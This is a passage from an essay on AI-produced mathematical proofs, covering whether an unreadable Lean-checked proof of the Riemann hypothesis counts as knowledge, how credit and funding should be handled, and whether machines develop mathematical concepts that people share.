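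This is encouraging, because the players learned something from a program that had never learned from people, and they needed only a small number of examples. But the study had only four players and no control group, so practice or slightly easier positions could account for part of the improvement. Matching AlphaZero's move also doesn't prove that a player understood why AlphaZero chose it. The player might have learned a rougher rule, such as to consider quiet moves more often.

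The experiment relied on several features of chess that mathematics mostly lacks. A grandmaster's answer is a single move, which the researchers could compare with AlphaZero's. They could also find many positions that illustrated the same concept, whereas a new idea in a proof may have appeared only once. The grandmasters already knew the pieces and rules in every example, but a reader of the Riemann proof may need years of study before the examples make sense.

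Unlike AlphaZero, language models can answer questions in words. They have also learned from human mathematics, so many of their ideas should be more familiar to people than AlphaZero's were.

The student network may be the easiest part of the experiment to adapt. Developers could give a machine's explanation of a proof to a weaker model and test whether it can then prove related theorems that it couldn't prove before. This would reward explanations that teach something, and a proof assistant could check the weaker model's proofs. However, an explanation that helps another machine might not help a person.

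## Is a checked proof that nobody understands mathematical knowledge?

About a year before Alpöge and Claude's proof, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg told the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof, saying "I just don't care that that exists." In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) replies that anyone who trusts Lean to check proofs has to accept Alpöge and Claude's. Cutts estimates that reading its code would take more than 13 working years, but nobody needs to read it to find out whether the proof is correct.

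People who disagree about whether such a proof counts as knowledge are partly answering different questions. One is whether people know the theorem is true, another is whether anyone can explain why, and a third is who deserves the credit. Gamburd observes that for about three centuries, publishing a proof settled all three at once, because it announced the result, named the people responsible and showed that they understood it.

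### Did computers bring experiments into mathematics?

Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that it was the first theorem people knew a posteriori, meaning partly from experience rather than by reasoning alone. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a person can check all of it. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof in a lifetime, because it relies on too many computer calculations. People therefore believe the result only because they trust the machine, and they base that trust on evidence about hardware and software, as a chemist bases trust in a thermometer on evidence about thermometers. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now includes experiments and their risk of error.

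Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof. A student who can't follow a professor's proof doesn't conclude that it is a proof in some new sense. If the computer used ordinary methods of proof, it produced an ordinary proof, and any worry about mistakes is about whether that proof is correct.

Teller seems right about the word "proof", but a weaker version of Tymoczko's argument still holds. Even if the computer produced an ordinary proof, people's only evidence that it did is the computer's output. The logician Dag Prawitz agrees that people know such a theorem only a posteriori. But he adds that a computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's, so empirical knowledge of a theorem need not be doubtful.

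Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a machine does not by itself make a mathematician's knowledge empirical. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his argument by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who proves a lemma in the morning and uses it in the afternoon relies on remembering that they proved it. If that made the final theorem empirical, most theorems would be empirical, and papers would need to include evidence about their authors' memories. Burge thinks people are entitled to trust their memory without testing it first, unless they have reason to doubt it. Appel and Haken's program checked cases as they would have done themselves, only faster, and they knew what it was doing at every stage, so they could trust it on the same terms.

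This reply works only for someone with no reason to doubt the checker. Somebody who knows about the kernel bugs of 2026 arguably needs positive evidence that a checker works, such as agreement among several independent ones (a public comparison that Breitner describes now includes 36). Gathering that evidence looks a lot like testing an instrument. Burge could answer that people who learn that their memory is poor also double-check their work, and this doesn't make their theorems empirical. Whether we call the knowledge empirical seems to matter little, since the risk of error is the same either way.

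Calculations done by hand carry the same risk. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that long calculations are partly empirical even when people do them. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that the four-colour proof also required people to examine about ten thousand cases by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and nobody seemed bothered about possible errors in it. Appel recalled that at an early talk, people over 40 couldn't believe that a computer proof was correct, while younger people couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

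Secco and Pereira note that Tymoczko also used "survey" in two senses, to mean either checking every step or taking in the proof as a whole. People can't check every step of the four-colour theorem's proof, but they can explain the plan and why the computer's cases are enough. For the Riemann proof, they can't check every step and don't yet understand the whole plan, so it is a harder case than the one Tymoczko had in mind.

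### When nobody knows how the machine found the proof

Burge's argument applies to programs whose workings people understand, which excludes language models. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned to classify whether a map needs more than four colours and has never been wrong. If its output were "four are enough" for every map that matters for the four-colour theorem, people would have strong evidence for the theorem, but it would be like the evidence from the track record of a genius whose explanations nobody understands. Duede and Davey don't count this as mathematical knowledge.

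They think a proof checker solves the problem. Suppose the opaque machine also writes out a proof in small logical steps, far too many for anyone to read. A second program, whose workings people do understand, checks them one by one. At any moment, someone could truthfully say what it is doing, such as confirming that a standard rule of logic permits step 15,435. The checker is then in the same position as Appel and Haken's program. On this view, people can know a theorem a priori even if they can't read the proof and don't know how the machine found it.

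The Riemann proof fits this description closely. People don't know how Claude came up with many of the steps, but they know how Lean's kernel checks them. If Duede and Davey are right, the Riemann hypothesis is now part of mathematical knowledge in the full sense.

### Must a proof make sense to people?

In the December 2026 article with De Toffoli, Duede took a less welcoming view of the Riemann result. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. In their view, a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check it all themselves. They can only do that if they understand it, so an archive that no one understands falls short of being a proof, even if every step is valid.

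Duede's two positions are mostly compatible if people can know a theorem without having a proof of it in this stricter sense. But De Toffoli and Duede also write that proofs have had to be intelligible to justify mathematical beliefs, whereas the earlier paper held that a transparent checker is enough.

Long human proofs are a good test of the stricter standard. Moradifam notes that mathematicians accept and use the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, even though they don't expect any one person to hold the entire proof in mind. The *Annals of Mathematics* also published Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, without a complete check. According to Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain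 it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations.

De Toffoli and Duede could reply that understanding can be spread across a community. For any part of the classification, some specialist can explain it to others, or once could. Nobody can yet explain the upper limit at the centre of the Riemann proof. This is a real difference, but it may not last. If specialists explain the upper limit in 2028, the archive will become a proof without anyone changing a line of it. And if a proof only has to be understandable to people in principle, it is too early to say that the archive is not a proof.

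The standard is harder to defend when applied to testimony. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often have to trust one another outside their own fields. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem rely on experts, and checking Wiles's proof themselves would take years of training. But anybody with a suitable computer can run a checker on the Riemann archive in less than half an hour, and a sceptical programmer can write a new checker. If the point of a proof is that nobody has to take anyone else's word for it, the archive does better than most journal articles. It fails only the standard's other requirement, that a proof should give people insight.

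Many mathematicians and philosophers treat formal proof as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson says that when mathematicians call a theorem "proved", they roughly mean they agree that all the ideas are in place for a formal, machine-checkable proof. It would be odd to accept an outline because it could be turned into a formal proof, and then reject the formal proof itself.

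*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* argues that the possibility of formalising an argument isn't what makes it good, because logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. The paper also argues that an incorrect proof can be extremely valuable. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, for example, but every correct one follows his strategy. By contrast, the paper holds that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are trying to do.

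That last claim seems too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because a checked proof would establish hundreds of theorems that now assume it. The paper accepts that knowing an unexplained theorem can help prove others. Its argument gives a better reason to want an explanation than to deny that people know the theorem.

The most natural conclusion is that people would know the Riemann hypothesis is true but mostly couldn't explain why. In 1978, Haken similarly distinguished a proof, as a sequence of elementary steps, from a demonstration that a person can read. Gamburd quotes him as saying that the computer could have printed the four-colour proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

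Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that people understand a result when they have absorbed the idea behind it well enough to rebuild the result themselves. If someone told him that 131 times 137 is four million, he would know without a calculator that this was wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. A calculator gives the correct answer, 17,947, but not the reason four million is wrong.

### Will an explanation follow?

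Some mathematicians expect machines to find proofs first and people to work out the ideas afterwards. Moradifam suggests that mathematicians may become less like builders and more like interpreters. Gamburd reports that Gowers surveyed the machines' successes in August 2026 and found that most were counterexamples. He attributed them to the machines' wide knowledge and their use of approaches that people would consider unpromising. As a harder test, he proposed proving theorems by methods that are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". A proof can pass this test even if nobody understands it when it first appears.

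The best evidence for this optimism is that experts explained the Jacobian counterexample within days and the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. But both were short enough for a person to work through, so they are weaker evidence that people could understand an archive with millions of lines. A smaller reason for optimism, from Li and colleagues, is that if AI proofs tend to rebuild results from first principles, readers can get used to this, much as they do to an author's habits.

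The evidence from the Riemann proof is mixed. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said his claim of a 250,000-page written version was a joke. The actual length is about 60,000 pages, and he expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. If he is right, the proof is as long as it is partly because nobody has tried to make it readable.

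But a proof can be shortened without being explained. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) tracked the community's efforts to condense the archive. In the first week, contributors trimmed the original by about a fifth. Anthropic's readable edition then replaced it, at about 478,000 lines by Dehaye's count (the usual figure is 300,000). Contributors made more than 2,000 further changes, but the length barely changed, and the number of definitions and theorems that the final result depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, who used to work on the zeta function, thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger idea, as the chessboard proof needed colour balance. However, the plateau had lasted only two days when Dehaye described it.

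### Who gets the credit?

In his announcement of the Riemann proof, Alpöge divides the credit fairly clearly between himself and Claude. He says, in a passage quoted in Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026), that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He takes credit for steering Claude to the right starting point, and writes that after that Claude "began to leave me in awe".

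Credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is harder to divide. Gamburd says the machine assembled its strategy from a human research programme. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years using pencil and paper to build solutions that blow up for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. People could reasonably credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the ideas, OpenAI's system for the proof and somebody else for an eventual explanation, but a single prize for "solving the problem" can't reflect all three contributions.

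In June 2026, an interdisciplinary group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which proposes professional guidelines. Li and colleagues quote its statement that proof has a dual purpose, "certainty and understanding". De Toffoli and Duede mention two of its guidelines, those to follow the principles of open science and to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Many people think AI companies have ignored them. Even if every author is human, mathematicians still have to decide how much credit those authors deserve when a machine supplied the decisive steps.

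How they decide affects jobs as well as reputations. Mathematicians spend years learning a subject, and universities pay them partly because they may prove something new. If machines prove the theorems first, this arrangement could collapse even if people can understand the machines' proofs.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that AI could destroy mathematics in this way while "barely" touching it. He describes a favourite theorem that he never wrote up. He thought of it just before his last invited conference talk and had time only to add a remark to the final slide. He had already left academia to found a machine-learning company and knew he would be too busy to write a clean proof. Bessis also notes that mathematics offers few large prizes or prestigious careers for anything except proving theorems. The profession would therefore hardly reward people for explaining machine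 proofs.

Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, similarly worries that administrators may conclude they no longer need to pay people to understand proofs, because machines can produce and check them. Park points out that it takes ten to fifteen years to train a mathematician, so a country that lets its departments shrink can't quickly rebuild them. In September 2023, West Virginia University voted to close its graduate programmes in mathematics to reduce a deficit. That was before AI could prove major theorems, so it shows only that departments were already vulnerable. Collas (2026) also thinks the urgent questions are about institutions, including whether anyone will keep funding the slow work that produces shared understanding.

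Dehaye's experience shows how the incentives can fail even for someone who wants to do this work. He had been using AI agents to build what he hoped would be a much shorter reading of the Riemann proof when Anthropic released its own shorter edition overnight. Dehaye published everything at once to establish that he had done his part first. He still has ideas for simplifying the proof, but considers one of them too big to pursue against the resources others are devoting to the problem.

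Gamburd fears that mathematicians will start to hide their work so that AI companies can't take it. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia showed Gerolamo Cardano his solution of the cubic equation only after making him swear to keep it secret. If mathematicians became that secretive again, machine proofs would be harder to explain, because experts would have less of one another's work to draw on.

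There is little evidence for these fears so far. AI also makes explanations easier to produce, as Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof shows, and contributors made more than 6,000 changes to the archive in a week. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics. The hundreds of lesser results from October are a better test of whether people will explain machine proofs when doing so brings little fame, and most of those results have not been explained yet.

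Ellenberg's position roughly implies that mathematicians should withhold acceptance of a machine's theorem until somebody can explain it. If this meant refusing to use the theorem, then even after a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would have to keep writing "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" in papers, despite having every reason to believe that it is. A milder version would let people use the theorem immediately but save the prizes and the most prestigious publications for whoever explains it. McBurnett quotes Tao as arguing for a similar shift, with less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest results.

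But prizes come only after the work, and explaining the Riemann proof could take years. Park proposes "comprehension residencies", in which mathematical institutes would pay people to reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs. Residents would have to produce an explanation instead of a new theorem.

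## Do the cases show shared concepts or alien ones?

If convergent realism is right, experts who study a machine's proof should find ideas in it that they already have or can learn. So far this has mostly happened. The unit distance disproof used number fields, the Jacobian counterexample came from multiplying polynomials, and the quasi-Riemann proof combined known techniques. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the experts had missed the unit distance construction, yet outside mathematicians simplified it.

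If strong incommensurability is true, some results will stay opaque. The best candidate is the upper limit in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but experts have had only about two weeks to explain it.

The count of cases therefore favours shared concepts, but several features of the record would produce a similar count even if machines could form concepts that people can't learn.

### Why the successes prove less than they seem to

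Language models learned their mathematics from people, so it is unsurprising when one uses a human concept such as a theta function. This makes human concepts look more universal than they may be. The effect could weaken over time. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) expects AI to solve many old problems using existing human literature, then asks what will happen when AI goes beyond "humanly digested mathematics" and builds on its own results. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann proof may be an early example, since it built on a machine proof that people had not digested.

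People also chose the problems. A system answering Erdős's question must end with a statement about points and distances, whatever it does along the way. If it had an alien concept that helped only with questions people would not think to ask, nobody would have seen it. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, repeat a complaint about OpenAI's October release: "Where are the conjectures?" They observe that the release added a great many statements to mathematics but did not change its language, questions or standards as visibly.

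Formal proofs add a third bias towards human concepts. A Lean proof can define anything, but Mathlib already contains many theorems about its own definitions and none about a new one. A system therefore has a reason to use the human definition even where another would suit the problem better. Lean's long proofs can also bias the evidence the other way, by making familiar ideas look alien. Someone who saw only the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem might well conclude that no person could have thought of the argument.

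The cases may also make shared concepts look more common than they are, because experts choose which results to explain. Suppose half of 400 machine results depend on concepts that people can't share, and experts have time to explain only 20. If they read the opening pages and give up on the results that make no sense, all 20 explanations would contain familiar ideas. The Riemann proof is a useful exception, because people are studying it for its fame and would do so however strange it was.

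Pierucci and colleagues see a similar bias in research on the insides of language models, and compare it with Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen any aliens. A network can represent an enormous variety of concepts, yet researchers keep finding ones they can name, such as refusal or truthfulness. But researchers usually start with a named property and search for it, and they often judge features by whether someone can label them. These methods would miss most alien concepts even if there were many.

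Both views therefore predict most of what has happened. Someone who believes in incommensurability can accept that models trained on human papers solve human problems with human ideas. But the successes count against the cruder claim that people would generally be unable to follow the mathematics of powerful AI systems.

### Starting from almost nothing

Systems that have never read human mathematics are a better test of whether machines arrive at the same concepts as people, although these systems have only reached elementary material. Small networks that learned addition and multiplication tables provide some of the best evidence that they do. The networks started with random numbers and repeatedly arrived at waves, representations and cosets. However, the researchers already knew these concepts from textbooks and might have missed unfamiliar ones.

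In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave a language model with random weights only the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory. Their system, Minimo, proposes a conjecture, tries to prove it and learns from the attempt. It aims for conjectures that it can only just prove, so they become harder as it improves. Training also made it better at proving theorems it had not seen, taken from a logic textbook and a teaching game about whole numbers. But Minimo can't introduce definitions, so it had to use the concepts in the axioms that people gave it.

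In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) went further by letting an agent choose its own lemmas, without telling it which theorems people care about. The agent began with three axioms about "if … then" and "not", plus the rule that X and "if X then Y" together give Y. At first it combined these at random. It tried to derive each result again, and kept a theorem as a lemma if the theorem was general and the agent had trouble deriving it a second time.

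The agent derived tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 as tools, including the principle of explosion, which says that a contradiction implies anything. The agent also found proofs for nine of 30 problems from a human textbook. This is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it sounds, because any program that lists tens of thousands of short theorems will probably include some that people know.

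Another of the tools looks pointless:

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

This theorem is the agent's second axiom with an unrelated assumption, D, inserted in the middle. GPT-5 had failed to prove A → (¬A → B), where ¬A means "not A", but it succeeded when the researchers supplied the agent's tools. Its proof used the theorem containing D together with explosion. Ota and colleagues remark that the theorem's usefulness is not obvious at first glance.

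The odd-looking theorem is not hard to explain, however. The agent's version of explosion is ¬A → (A → B), which has the same two assumptions as GPT-5's target in the opposite order. If D is A, the theorem and the first two axioms are enough to swap the assumptions. A person might never have thought to keep this theorem, but can see what it is for after working through it on paper for a few minutes.

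### Machines that make their own definitions

New definitions are a more direct test of whether machines and people arrive at the same concepts. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, arrived at the definition of a prime number and the conjecture that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes. It relied on 243 rules of thumb, so its choices partly reflected Lenat's taste. A later program, Simon Colton's HR, defined the numbers that are divisible by their own count of divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. It turned out that two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990.

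*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents Fermat, a modern successor to HR. Its most basic version starts with zero, equality and the operation of adding one. It makes new concepts by applying general rules to old ones, such as repeating an operation or counting the things that meet a condition. From this start, Fermat reached addition, which is repeated adding of one, and multiplication, which is repeated addition. It also reached divisibility (x divides y if some number times x equals y) and the standard function that counts a number's divisors. When it started with ordinary arithmetic, it also reached powers and prime numbers.

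The rules allow an enormous number of other concepts, so Fermat needs a way to decide which are interesting. A language model wrote and revised candidate scoring programs, and the researchers kept those that led Fermat to find the most items on a list of 180 from a human textbook. This selection pushes Fermat towards human concepts.

An older scoring rule, which doesn't use the list, prefers concepts that take few steps to build. From the barest start, it found an average of 8.2 items on the list in a one-minute run, compared with 4.7 for random choices and 10.2 for the best of the new scoring methods. Preferring simple concepts therefore accounts for much of the agreement on the first few concepts. From ordinary arithmetic, the older rule found 8.6 items and the best new method found 24, so agreement with the textbook depended much more on training towards it. Even the best scoring programs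 filled Fermat's theories with redundant statements about equality.

The most sophisticated concept such a system has recovered is homology, which measures the holes in a shape. By Euler's formula, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for a cube or any other solid without dents. But a square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0 because of the hole. Homology explains the difference by counting, among other things, the independent loops on a surface that don't enclose a patch of it. The cube has none and the frame has two.

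In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine could find this connection from examples. One program proposes formulas that fit a collection of surfaces, while an opponent controls which surfaces it receives. The first program gets its largest reward when a prover can prove its statement. The complete system produced a statement relating Euler's sum to the homology counts. Euler's sum appeared in about 2.5% of its statements and the loop count in 5.7%. The formula-fitting program alone produced 750 statements, and neither quantity appeared in any of them.

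The reward for provable statements did not refer to holes or Euler, so this is fair evidence that the search for proofs can lead a machine to a human concept. But people had already described each surface by two matrices and supplied the rank and nullity of each, which measure how much information a matrix keeps and loses. The loop count is the nullity of one matrix minus the rank of the other, so the system only had to find the right subtraction. The historical breakthrough was to describe surfaces with algebra at all. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this preparation is hard to control for.

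### Would a stronger machine need the same concepts?

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) that any machine needs concepts, because there are too many provable statements. If you start with ten statements, join every pair with "and", and then do the same to the results, you have roughly 10¹⁰²⁴ statements after ten rounds, nearly all of them worthless. Even a machine a billion times faster than people would have to work in areas where good definitions keep proofs short.

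This is a strong argument that machines will have concepts, but a weaker one that they will share ours. Barkeshli and colleagues don't assume that mathematics had to develop as it did, and they compare it with the history of life, which depended on chance events as well as the tight constraints of natural selection.

Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, suggests that machines might need fewer concepts than people do. People can hold only a few things in mind and lose track of long calculations, so they work hard to develop ideas that shorten the remaining search. On this account, human mathematics is "concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak". A machine with more computing power could search for longer and do without some of these ideas.

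That would explain several opaque results without appealing to alien concepts. People shortened the chessboard proof, for example, by adding the idea of colour balance. If Asvin G. is right, people facing an opaque proof may often have to invent a concept the machine never had, rather than learn one from it.

### Can a checked proof be incommensurable?

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend brought the word incommensurability into the philosophy of science in 1962. They argued that scientific terms get their meaning partly from the theory around them, so a new theory can change what the old words mean. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Afterwards the word "planet" covered a different set of bodies, and no simple dictionary could translate every old claim about planets into a new one. Feyerabend's example was impetus, which medieval physicists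 thought kept a thrown stone moving. In Newton's physics, nothing is needed to keep the stone moving, so no Newtonian quantity plays that role.

Kuhn also thought that rival schools could disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. He later stressed that a historian can learn the older language, much as a child learns a first language, even if parts of it cannot be translated exactly. His view is milder than strong incommensurability, which rules out such learning.

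Differences in meaning can't cause the same trouble inside a single formal system. Every new definition in Lean expands into earlier ones, and eventually into basic terms that everyone has accepted. If a machine and a mathematician use a word differently, the mathematician can expand both definitions and compare them. The expansion may be far too long to read, and some theorems have no short proof in a given system, but both can happen without an alien concept.

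Kuhn's point about which problems matter still holds, because two mathematical communities could accept the same statements and find different ones important. Hadari and Koberda say that a faithful translation between two communities would have to preserve which statements follow from which, and that translating a statement there and back would have to return something provably equivalent. They add that such a translation still might not carry over the examples a community works with or the way it organises its theorems.

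A reader can get lost in a proof because they can't follow a step or because they can't see the point of a concept. More detail solves the first problem, and a proof assistant can always provide it, but it doesn't solve the second. For example, anyone can check whether a number has exactly two divisors or exactly nine. Numbers with exactly two are primes, and people who have factorised a few numbers can see why they deserve a name. If a machine kept introducing numbers with exactly nine divisors, such as 36, a reader could verify every line and still not know why it used them.

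Initial bafflement is poor evidence that a machine's concept is alien, because people often miss the point of human concepts too. Hadari and Koberda mention Property (T), David Kazhdan's condition on the representations of a group, which looked obscure at first. Kazhdan's original paper did not fully explain how useful the property would be, but it later became important in many parts of mathematics.

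Strong incommensurability would need a concept whose point people still could not see after years of using it. The most likely cause is a limit on human capacity. An idea might make sense only to someone who could keep ten thousand cases in mind at once. Hadari and Koberda allow for this, writing that some ways of organising mathematics may be beyond a community's capacity to abstract, however long it has. Nobody has found an example, though it is hard to say how anyone would recognise one.

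On balance, machines seem more likely to share human mathematical concepts than to develop alien ones, mainly because small systems have reached known structures without reading about them. A common logic also removes one way translation can fail. But the evidence from small systems comes from elementary mathematics, and the impressive research results stay close to the human literature. Neither gives much reason for confidence about what machines might produce after years of building on their own work.

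### Biology, strategy and smell

Mathematics is unusually favourable to shared concepts, because its statements are exact and a program can check its proofs. In biology, an experiment can show that a drug works without showing that the model's reason for suggesting it was right. A business strategy might succeed by luck or for reasons nobody can state, and no program can check which. People can be sure that a machine's theorem is true even if they don't understand it, but they usually can't be sure that its advice is right unless they understand it.

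A concept inside a network also has no definition to expand. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of the Principal Odor Map, a model that arranges molecules by how they smell. The arrangement also predicts how distantly related animals respond to those molecules in their receptors, nerves and behaviour, so the model has evidently captured something real. But people have few words for smells, and many people couldn't say what a direction on the map means.

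This example separates two claims that convergent realism tends to combine. Different learners might converge because the world has real structure, but people might still lack the concepts for some of it. Researchers disagree about how much even the models converge. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models tend towards the same statistical picture of reality as they become more capable. Pierucci and colleagues report that a later test that corrected for model size found much weaker evidence for overall agreement, although the models still tended to agree on which things are most alike. They add that two models could share a concept that no person understands.

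People will therefore probably find it harder to learn from machines in other fields than the successes in mathematics suggest. The difficulties in mathematics may not carry over either. The Riemann proof is hard partly because it needs so much abstract theory, while a biologist can at least alter a cell and see what happens.

### Experiments that could separate the two views

Barkeshli and colleagues imagine two groups of mathematicians who can't communicate with each other but can both consult an all-knowing oracle, and ask whether the groups would develop similar mathematics or diverge indefinitely. Hadari and Koberda propose a practical version with isolated communities of AI agents. A small first experiment could use networks of dots and lines. One community would have to record its examples and conjectures, another could choose whether to do so, and a third would mostly search for formal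 proofs. The researchers would then compare the concepts each community produced.

Hadari and Koberda call a concept that keeps reappearing from very different starting points a conceptual attractor. Recurrence alone would not show that a concept is inevitable, because the communities might share training data or a design that favours it, so the experiment would have to vary both. It could also vary computing power to test Asvin G.'s suggestion. If he is right, some human concepts should become rarer as the communities get better at long calculations.

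Another option is to train a system only on texts written before a certain date, such as 1800, and see whether it invents groups. Asking a current model to forget what it knows about groups would not work, because that knowledge would still influence what it produced. But the supply of older texts is small by the standards of modern training.

In each of these experiments, someone has to decide when two concepts are the same. Hadari and Koberda point out that a failed search for a translation doesn't show that none exists, and that the system making the comparison has its own language and standards. A judge trained on human mathematics would be good at recognising groups presented in an unfamiliar form but bad at noticing anything else, which would again bias the results towards convergence.

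These experiments would show whether machines agree with one another and with the history of mathematics, but not whether people can learn a machine's concepts. To test that, researchers could take concepts from an isolated community of machines and keep those that help other machines solve new problems, as the agent's lemmas helped GPT-5. They could then spend several months teaching these concepts to mathematicians, along with equally unfamiliar human concepts from a distant field. If the mathematicians learned to use both kinds about equally well, that would be good evidence for shared concepts. If they mastered the human concepts but never solved anything with some of the machine concepts, that would be the first serious evidence for strong incommensurability.

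The hardest part might be choosing the concepts. Abouzaid and colleagues found a way to test AI proofs on unpublished problems, but they write that they have no concrete proposals yet for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.
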